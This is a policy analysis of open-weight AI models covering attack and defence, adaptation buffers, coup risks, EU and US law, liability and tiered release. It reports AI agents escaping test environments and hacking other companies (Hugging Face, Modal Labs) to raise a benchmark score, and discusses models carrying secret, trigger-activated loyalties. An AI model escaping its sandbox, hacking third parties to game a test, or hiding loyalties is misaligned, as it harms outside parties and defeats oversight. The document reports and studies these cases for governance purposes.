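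Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never asked for a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He asked instead for three measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work. Amodei thinks China might agree to some cooperation against biological weapons, since these weapons threaten China too.

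He disputed the letter's main safety claim. In his view, it is at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more than defenders.

Both sides had money at stake. Free models bring business to the chip and cloud companies among the signatories, and others, such as Uber and Spotify, could gain from cheaper AI. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and its first two measures would hold back Chinese competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed, however, because Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and both signed, though not at first.

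### Attack and defence

The offence-defence balance describes how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. It can differ greatly between fields, even when both sides use the same model.

The letter's argument is stronger for software. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, still unreleased in April, found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Once a program's maker knows about a flaw, it can write one fix and copy it to every customer for almost nothing.

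After a software flaw is fixed, owners still have to install the fix. Suppose a million machines have the flaw, and each week half of the remaining owners install the fix. Meanwhile, attackers can learn about the flaw by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. If they need four weeks to turn this into a working attack, they can reach the 62,500 machines still exposed, but if an AI model lets them do it in a day, they can reach about 906,000. AI could therefore help attackers more than defenders even when defenders find every flaw first, unless owners also install fixes much faster.

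Publishing a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same tool at the same time. Defenders are better off than if only attackers had such a model, but worse off than if they had a head start, which a closed developer can provide by letting the makers of important software use the model first. But the developer chooses who gets the head start and may leave out a small firm or a foreign hospital. Hugging Face's use of the open-weight GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents is a real example of what the signatories have in mind. But Hugging Face has many AI experts, and the small, weakly defended companies that Kimi K3 could probably attack are much less likely to have anyone who could use it to protect them.

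Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The first vaccines were ready in under a year, but people still had to manufacture, ship and inject billions of doses. A better model might shorten vaccine design, but that was already quick compared with production and delivery.

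Nobody can vaccinate a million people overnight, as a company can send a software fix to a million computers, and the virus keeps copying itself in the meantime. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every week, it passes six billion in 26 weeks. Real epidemics slow down long before that, because people avoid one another and become immune, but defence is still harder than it is with software. Amodei gives no measurements for his claim about how easily a model could help make a biological weapon, and the laboratory trial with novices in 2025 found no clear effect. But his argument that defence is slow doesn't depend on that trial.

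Wide access also brings smaller benefits in this field. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which someone could easily use to find new toxins. Fairly few people, mostly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from using the tool themselves. Everyone else can benefit from the medicines without having the tool.

### The adaptation buffer

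A capability that only one company has today will probably be widely available before long. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before that happens an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

She distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of ability. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, so only a few organisations can do it and governments can keep track of them. But any given level gets cheaper to reach, and something that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October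 2024. If the danger is that a novice could make smallpox, the fixed level matters, and a government would have to watch more and more people to keep that level of ability scarce.

Governments have limited nuclear weapons, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that this took decades of diplomacy, constant spending and even military confrontation. It was possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount needed kept shrinking until the traces in the soil made anyone with enough land a suspect.

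*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. It calls on governments to also reduce the harm expected from a capability once it has spread.

Toner, who stresses that she isn't an expert in either field, sketches what governments could do with the time. Against cyberattacks, they could help the operators of power grids and water systems rebuild their defences, get the best models' abilities into ordinary security software before criminals have them, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Against engineered disease, they could get companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and fund treatments that work against many viruses. Much of this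 involves no AI, and hardly any of it requires public access to the dangerous model.

The length of the buffer depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones and how early people see the capability coming. UK AISI put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months. If tests on closed models also gave a year's warning, defenders would have 16 to 19 months. That is long enough to repair a lot of software, but probably not to develop a universal flu vaccine and build factories for it. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer with better forecasts and modest delays before open equivalents appear. She thought the buffer had already begun for the ability to help novices make known viruses, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

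A shorter lag between closed and open models makes open models a better alternative, but it gives defenders less time. People who want customers to be able to leave Anthropic have reason to hope that open models catch up quickly at checking contracts and writing code but stay well behind at designing biological viruses. Hacking is harder to separate from the useful abilities, because it takes much of the same skill as ordinary programming.

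A buffer could also disappear if someone discovered a technique that made models already on the internet much better at hacking, leaving defenders no time to adapt. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval. She also doubts that adapting over time would work against AI systems that escape human control, since nobody has experience with that problem.

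Gomes raises a different objection, that restricting access will lead people to turn to sources nobody monitors. He cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that employees ignore bans on services they can open in a browser, but much weaker evidence about a dangerous model whose weights nobody has published, because people have nowhere else to get it.

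### Using AI to seize power

The attackers discussed so far have been outsiders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider people who already hold high positions. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and describe three ways this might happen.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Today, even a dictator needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse or talk. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If machines do most of the work and only three people need to know, the chance rises to about 86%.

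Open weights don't block this route and could make it easier. A company that hosts its own model can refuse to supply one that follows unlawful orders, although a government may be able to force it. If the weights are published, the government can fine-tune the model to follow those orders and run it on its own machines, including public compute. Citizens with their own copies could organise and investigate, but they couldn't restore the soldier's ability to refuse. Rules on which orders military AI may obey, and how many people must approve them, address the problem more directly.

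Someone at an AI developer could also give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it appears to serve its users but works for one person when it gets the chance. Because models increasingly help build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, and eventually into military systems.

Openness helps more with detecting hidden loyalties. Outsiders can search published weights for signs of one without asking the developer, and public compute gives them the machines to do it. An army that uses the same model can check that its copy is identical to the one they tested. But a loyalty might affect the model's behaviour only after a rare signal that no tester thinks to try. Open-source AI, which includes the training data and code, would give investigators more evidence to examine. If they still missed the loyalty, any model built on the published one might inherit it.

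The third route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have the only AI systems able to plan a takeover, design new weapons or break into the other side's computers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share capabilities with several independent groups, so that no faction has them alone. Open weights would share them most widely, provided open models stayed close behind the leading ones. But the danger is greatest when AI speeds up AI research, and that is also when the leader's unreleased models are likely to be furthest ahead.

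Having the same model wouldn't make the two sides equal either. A faction with 100,000 chips could run over 1,500 times as many copies of Kimi K3 as a newspaper with 64 chips. Public compute could narrow that gap for courts, legislatures and universities, but only if the people plotting the coup couldn't switch it off. Amodei adds that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its own army and security services. Whether foreign companies release their models' weights would make no difference to who could use that model.

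### Use without a say

Companies often describe publishing a model as democratising AI. Seger and colleagues find four different meanings in the phrase:

- *Use:* more people can use AI systems.
- *Development:* more people can help design, build and change them.
- *Profits:* more people share in the money that AI earns.
- *Governance:* more people have influence over how others use, build and share AI, and over who gets the profits.

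Open weights let more people use AI, and let more people with enough compute develop it. Public compute helps with both. Neither does much to spread the profits from AI beyond lowering prices, and downloading Kimi K3 gives a citizen no more influence over Moonshot's next release.

Decisions to publish can themselves be undemocratic. When Stability AI published the image model Stable Diffusion, it made an irreversible decision on behalf of everyone the model might affect. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, defended publishing it by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", but Stability AI was also unelected. Being able to download an image model does not help a woman whose colleague uses it to make fake nude pictures of her.

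For this reason, Seger and colleagues put governance ahead of the other three. People might choose through a fair process to restrict a model, as they restrict some medicines, and that would be more democratic than an open release they didn't want. Seger and colleagues suggest legislation, public hearings, or assemblies of randomly chosen citizens who question experts before deciding.

This is hard to apply to a technology that crosses borders. Brazilians have no vote on Chinese export rules, and Seger and colleagues concede that existing democratic institutions can settle only what happens within democratic countries. A company that consults an assembly can also ignore it unless the law says otherwise. A vote offers little protection if the government that should carry it out controls all the machines and refuses. In that situation, having their own model would be of some value to people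 even without a formal say.

### Slowing AI down on purpose

On 28 July, four days after the companies' letter, employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They fear that AI systems will soon do much of the research that improves AI, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results.

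By 2 August, 1,324 employees had signed the open letter, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough early count of signatories: about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so within a week OpenAI had supported both open weights and the means to slow AI. These positions are compatible, since a company can want current models to circulate while wanting future ones to arrive more slowly.

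Axios describes the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each would lose ground by slowing down alone. The dilemma is harder to escape with more participants. If each developer has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them keep it is 59% with five developers (0.9^5) and about 0.5% with fifty.

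An agreement to slow development of the best models mainly has to cover whoever has a very large number of chips. It doesn't need to cover most people who download a model, because they couldn't train a better one. Wide access makes such an agreement harder indirectly, because once open models can do AI research themselves, a group with fewer chips could make progress that the agreement was meant to prevent. New public compute could also add to the groups it must cover, though a treaty can bind the governments that own the machines.

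China is the obvious obstacle to slowing AI development. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini asks why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. If American laboratories stopped and Chinese ones continued at the same pace, a four-month lead would disappear in four months, or somewhat later if Chinese developers had relied on distilling new American models. Dean Ball, who signed the request to Washington, thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to begin with.

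Other critics objected to the letter for opposite reasons. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the companies could simply stop, but this overlooks the pressure the signatories describe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter greatly understated the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called tight control of AI "abandoning our values" on the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter. In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, according to a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026).

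The American government has shown how quickly it can act when there are few companies to deal with. The June export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. No government could have done the same to a model that people had already downloaded. Whether this power is reassuring depends on how officials use it. Lawfare describes the process as arbitrary, with unknown standards and contested legal authority, and suggests that a company's relations with the government may matter as much as the safety of its model. The power to halt a dangerous model also lets officials block a model from a company they dislike, or keep the best version of a model for themselves.

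### Closed is not contained

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They then hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score in a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training.

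OpenAI hadn't published the weights of the model involved, and no criminal had asked it to attack anyone. Keeping a model private therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders are safe from it. Private weights can also leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers and others it had approved, and someone leaked them within a week.

None of this makes publishing a model's weights safer. If OpenAI had released the model's weights, anyone could have run it without a locked environment, and OpenAI could not have paused their copies. The attack also doesn't show that closed developers lose control of their agents more often than people who run open models, because someone whose agent misbehaves on a private machine may never notice or report it. The attack required a capable model, a goal that rewarded breaking in, and a test environment with a way out, and all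 three could also be present when someone runs an open-weight model.

The attack does weaken the case for relying only on keeping models closed. Lawfare had warned that rules about releasing models don't address the dangers of using them inside the companies that build them. A government ban on OpenAI publishing this model, or even selling access to it, would not have protected Hugging Face.

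## Laws that decide which weights may be published

A government worried about open-weight models can regulate their training, the publication of their weights, their export, the companies that host them, or the businesses that build on them, and each option affects different people.

| Stage | Whom the law can reach | An example in force or proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers and whoever supplies their chips | An American rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad |
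| Publication | The developer, before the weights go out | EU safety duties for the largest models |
| Hosting | Companies that run a model for others | The American order that took Fable 5 offline |
| Commercial use | Businesses that build on a model | A possible American duty to disclose the use of Chinese models |
| Export | Whoever sends the technology abroad | China's draft licences for large models |

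A law can also treat the parts of an AI system differently. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) classify AI openness separately for compute, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a host gives a model). A law against "open AI" in general would cover published datasets as well as published weights, although the two pose quite different dangers.

### Why control weakens after publication

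Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A closed developer's servers are one such chokepoint, as the June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. The US Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required a licence for any foreign person to use the models, even someone living in the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a second letter on 26 June made an exception for "certain trusted partners", and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards. The government never published either letter in the Federal Register, the official record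 of American regulations.

A letter like that would achieve little against a model whose weights are public. American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, and the government would have to find everyone with a copy. Even Kimi K3's weights take only about three hours to download on a gigabit connection and fit on a portable drive.

The Biden administration accepted this limit in its export rule of January 2025, which, Gomes explains, controlled the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones. A developer could therefore have escaped the control by publishing its weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule later that year. The law is unsettled even for closed models. For example, a post on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad sends its model a prompt and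 receives a reply.

Chips are a better point of control than weights, because people still need chips after they have the weights. On 16 November, the Commerce Department posted a rule against supplying Chinese companies with computing power from restricted chips located in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reports that the department claims the practice has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies doing it. The rule could slow the training of the next Chinese model and make large models harder to host, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a small model on a laptop.

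### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Under Article 53, the developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, is exempt from the first two requirements but must still have the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

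The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "free and open-source" strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or adds conditions once a product has a certain number of users. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably fails this test because its licence sets conditions for large hosts and popular products. Apertus, which has a standard open licence, should pass.

The exemption does not apply at all to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely because of a model's abilities or reach. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the Act's preamble, safety measures may be harder to apply once a model is public.

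The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Apertus took about 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token, and training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Apertus trained on 15 trillion, so Kimi K3 has very probably crossed it. The developer of a model above the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue that the model isn't dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has many users.

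The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a recall can't retrieve weights from private machines, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no property in Europe. The Commission has far more influence before publication, and mainly over companies that want to keep doing business in Europe.

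### A small firm fine-tunes a large model

Suppose a ten-person company in Lyon fine-tunes Kimi K3.1 Pro on a billion tokens of legal documents and sells the result to law firms. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes responsible for the model itself only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much computation that was, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

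- Fine-tuning: 6 × 104 billion × 1 billion = about 6.2 × 10^20 calculations.
- Limit: 10^25 ÷ 3 = about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

The company is more than 5,000 times below the limit, so the duties to test the model and report incidents stay with Moonshot. For the product it sells, the company must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. If it sold the same assistant to judges to help them interpret the law, the Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses would apply once they take effect.

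If Moonshot had clearly excluded the EU from the places where people could use its model, the guidelines would treat the Lyon company as the model's provider when it put the product on the European market. The ten-person company would then be responsible for the safety tests for a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

The limit is sensible for a company like this, but it doesn't measure danger very well. Someone could remove Kimi's refusals with far less than a third of the original computation and publish the result, and the guidelines wouldn't make that person responsible for the altered model.

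### American policy in December 2026

No US federal law requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump asked companies to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the period was 90 days in an earlier draft. The order also rules out using its testing programme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

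The White House explained its testing framework to AI companies on 4 August but didn't publish it, so the details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework covers only closed American models with leading abilities in cybersecurity. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open-weight models are also exempt. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), officials might still review an exempt model if its abilities later improved sharply. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the framework was still secret and that outsiders couldn't be sure which models it covered.

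The government can test Chinese models without their developers' cooperation, as it did with GLM-5.2. But by exempting open models, it gives up the chance to find a problem before the weights are public, which matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes the exemption, arguing that developers should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

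The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress in early September, would promote American open models and leave developers free to publish them. According to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the bill would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". The editorial calls this a double standard.

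The FRONTIER Act, the safety bill introduced on 23 July, would make developers of frontier models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The June draft behind it applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). It would have required them to have an outside audit every six months and to disclose, before each release, which risks they had assessed and what they had done about them. Fines would have reached $1 million per violation per day. None of these rules forbids publishing weights, but a company could hardly publish them after disclosing that they were dangerous.

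California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A developer with over $500 million in revenue must publish its safety framework, report on each new model before release and tell the state about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have comparable laws, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. By ChinaTalk's estimate, the largest Chinese training run up to October used a fifth of California's threshold, so the state's law did not apply to the Chinese companies that published the best open models.

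In the November elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They don't take over until January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Republican Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a vote in December. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. The original would have overridden state laws on how companies build models, while her version would override only those less strict than the federal law.

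At the start of December, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. The new majorities make a safety law more likely next year, but Trump can veto it. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him.

### Would a ban work?

If Congress forbade American companies to publish the weights of advanced models, the ban would be fairly easy to enforce, since there are few such companies and they publish under their own names. But it would stop very little now. If it had blocked the release of Amazon's Ergo, for example, criminals could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about 12 weeks ahead of Ergo by Raschka's count. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open models probably wouldn't slow China and would push universities, start-ups and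 governments around the world towards Chinese ones.

Large companies would obey a ban on using Chinese models, but a fraudster with a private copy would ignore it, so the ban might reduce dependence on China without doing much about misuse. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a House inquiry into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which use Chinese models. The inquiry found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token, so a ban could be expensive for such companies. They can address some of the security risk without one. DoorDash, for example, treats everything the model produces as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model's files.

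The administration has not imposed a ban. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported in November that officials had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

The government could also forbid companies to host or distribute a particular model. This might work against a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run on their own machines. American hosts such as Fireworks and Together would have to stop serving it, though customers could turn to hosts abroad. A ban on a small model would be harder to enforce, because people can run it on their own laptops and the government would have to search them to find it.

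R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. As with marginal risk, the answer depends on whether an equivalent is already public. If an American company were about to publish the first open model with some dangerous ability, and foreign developers were six months behind, a ban could delay public access to that ability by six months. That is a good argument for a power to stop particular releases, but not for a general ban on open weights, which would mostly affect models whose equivalents are already on the internet.

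### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraints*, which stop people from publishing something in the first place. In the 1990s, the State Department used its export rules to refuse Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, permission to publish an encryption program. As Lawfare recounts, a federal court held that the program's source code was speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion, which weakened this famous case as a precedent.

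Weights differ from source code because nobody writes them by hand or can read them. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another as well as to instruct machines, but they can't explain anything to a reader with a list of 2.8 trillion numbers. One reply is that people can't read the numbers in a music file either, and a government couldn't ban a song by calling it data. But a music file holds a particular performance that somebody wanted others to hear, while weights can produce text that their developer never thought of and, with the right software, can break into a computer.

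Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. One Lawfare article argues that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, but concedes that this is contestable. Another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, calls the free-speech objection to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, quite weak, though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

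If courts treated weights as pure speech, the government would need a compelling reason to restrict them and would have to use the least restrictive means. If courts thought a rule targeted what weights do rather than what they express, the government would need only an important reason and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that reason. A rule against publishing models that demonstrably help people make biological weapons might survive either test. A ban on all open weights would probably fail the stricter one because it would cover thousands of harmless models.

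*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to forbid a film, it must promptly go to court and prove its case, and the court must also decide quickly. Later cases also require clear criteria, so that officials can't refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

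Congress itself would probably have to create a licensing system for AI models, because the Supreme Court has held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) also finds that the Constitution significantly limits how the government can govern AI. The June letter to Anthropic would be a poor model for a licensing system, because it was secret and came without warning. The classified hacking tests that the June order calls for would cause a similar problem, since a developer can't easily challenge a test it isn't allowed to see. Letting a judge examine the test in private would help somewhat.

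### Suing the developer

A government could let developers publish weights freely but make them pay for the harm that follows. In an ordinary American negligence case, the victim must show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Developers can argue that a criminal's deliberate act caused the harm instead, but this defense doesn't always protect a company that could have foreseen the crime.

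Causation is very hard to prove. In the earlier example, a new open model raised the number of successful frauds from 145 to 150 a year. The chance that the release caused any one victim's fraud is 5 ÷ 150, or about 3.3%, and a civil court usually requires more than 50%. All 150 victims could therefore sue and lose, even though the release caused five of the frauds. American courts have occasionally dealt with a similar problem by making drug manufacturers pay in proportion to their market share. A developer that paid 3.3% of every victim's loss would pay for five frauds in total, which is the right amount. But someone would have to estimate the 3.3%, usually with few records to go on.

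Voluntary promises may make carelessness easier to prove. On 29 September, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on controls and audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A developer that published weights without tests its competitors routinely perform would then find it harder to defend itself.

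The EU's new product liability directive covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects a hobbyist but might not protect a company that publishes weights to attract customers. The Lyon company couldn't use the exemption for its own product just because the model inside was free. A court can presume that a defect caused an injury if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. That should help a patient injured by a faulty AI medical assistant more than the victim of a criminal who deliberately altered a model.

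Websites that distribute models are less directly involved in the harm. American law generally protects sites from liability for material that users upload, but whether this covers weights is unsettled. European law protects a site until it knows about illegal content and fails to act. Hugging Face would therefore have a stronger reason to remove a model after a specific complaint than to examine all 3 million models on its site in advance.

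### Do testing duties protect incumbents?

Critics of safety rules, such as David Sacks, say that large AI companies support the rules to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If tests and audits cost $5 million a year, that would be a quarter of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's $65 billion. If the rules drove small publishers of open weights out of the market, they would weaken the competition that limits what Anthropic can charge.

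The usual reply is to exempt less capable models, and most existing rules and proposals do this in some form, but they measure different things. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act and the main duties in SB 53 have a revenue threshold, which protects small companies but would also exempt one with a very dangerous model. A threshold based on computation would cover that company if its training run were large enough. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly dangerous models over time. Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring the danger itself, but someone has to pay for them. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, and if the agency used part of that to test small developers' models itself, those developers would avoid most of the fixed cost.

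An exemption for weaker models would preserve most of the competition on price, because everyday tasks don't need a model near the threshold. It would be less help to a small company about to catch up with the leaders, since its model would lose the exemption just as it became a serious rival.

Any waiting period should also apply to closed models. A 30-day wait for tests would increase Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag by almost a third if it applied only to open models, but wouldn't change the lag if it applied to both kinds. The White House framework currently asks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to wait for tests while their open competitors release models whenever they like, so whatever its other faults, it doesn't protect the incumbents.

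## Designs that combine access with oversight

Researchers and think tanks have proposed at least six options for a government that doesn't want to forbid a model's release or leave the decision entirely to its developer. The easiest way to compare them is to apply each to the same hypothetical model.

Model X is strong at programming and can help a skilled attacker exploit software flaws. It is eight months behind the best closed models at both and, like Kimi K3, takes 64 chips to run. Its developer hasn't published the weights. UK AISI estimates that the best open models are less than eight months behind in cybersecurity, so criminals can probably already download a model that is at least as good at exploiting flaws. But nobody can be certain, because the tests are rough and Model X might be unusually good at one kind of attack.

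### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose keeping most models open and creating restricted channels for those that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Approved researchers could download these models, while others could use them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where people can experiment with a model without getting its weights. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Developers who want to stay open would have to invest in vetting, monitoring and hardware.

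Toh and Jain sort access by what people want to use AI for, and propose three tiers:

- *Learning:* small models, deliberately limited in ability, that anyone can download anonymously.
- *Exploration:* more capable models for research and business, with registration and identity checks that tighten as ability rises.
- *Frontier:* the most capable models, which only vetted organisations can use, through a service that records what they do.

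An independent body, such as a national safety institute, would give each system a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

Model X might score 2 for capability because it is behind the frontier, 1 for its field, and 2 because developers will use it. It might score 3 for autonomy, because a programming agent that works unattended for hours is near the top of Toh and Jain's autonomy scale. The overall score is the highest of the four, which is 3, so nobody could download Model X. The same weights would score lower in a chatbot that only answers questions, but anyone who had them could add the software that turns a chatbot into an agent, so a careful assessor would score the agent.

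A test of marginal risk would probably give the opposite answer. The American company Thinking Machines relied on one when it published the weights of its Inkling models. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that people could already download models at least as dangerous. By the same reasoning, Model X's weights could be published too. But Thinking Machines was judging its own product, and it concedes that it hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving a more dangerous model from monitored use to hosted fine-tuning, or from there to open weights.

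If Model X's tier proves too strict, an assessor can relax it later, but released weights can't be recalled. A period of hosted use gives problems time to appear. Tech Policy Press describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems, because the outside firm running it had set the test up wrongly. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, 27 days after opening the model to the public as a service, when it could still withdraw the model.

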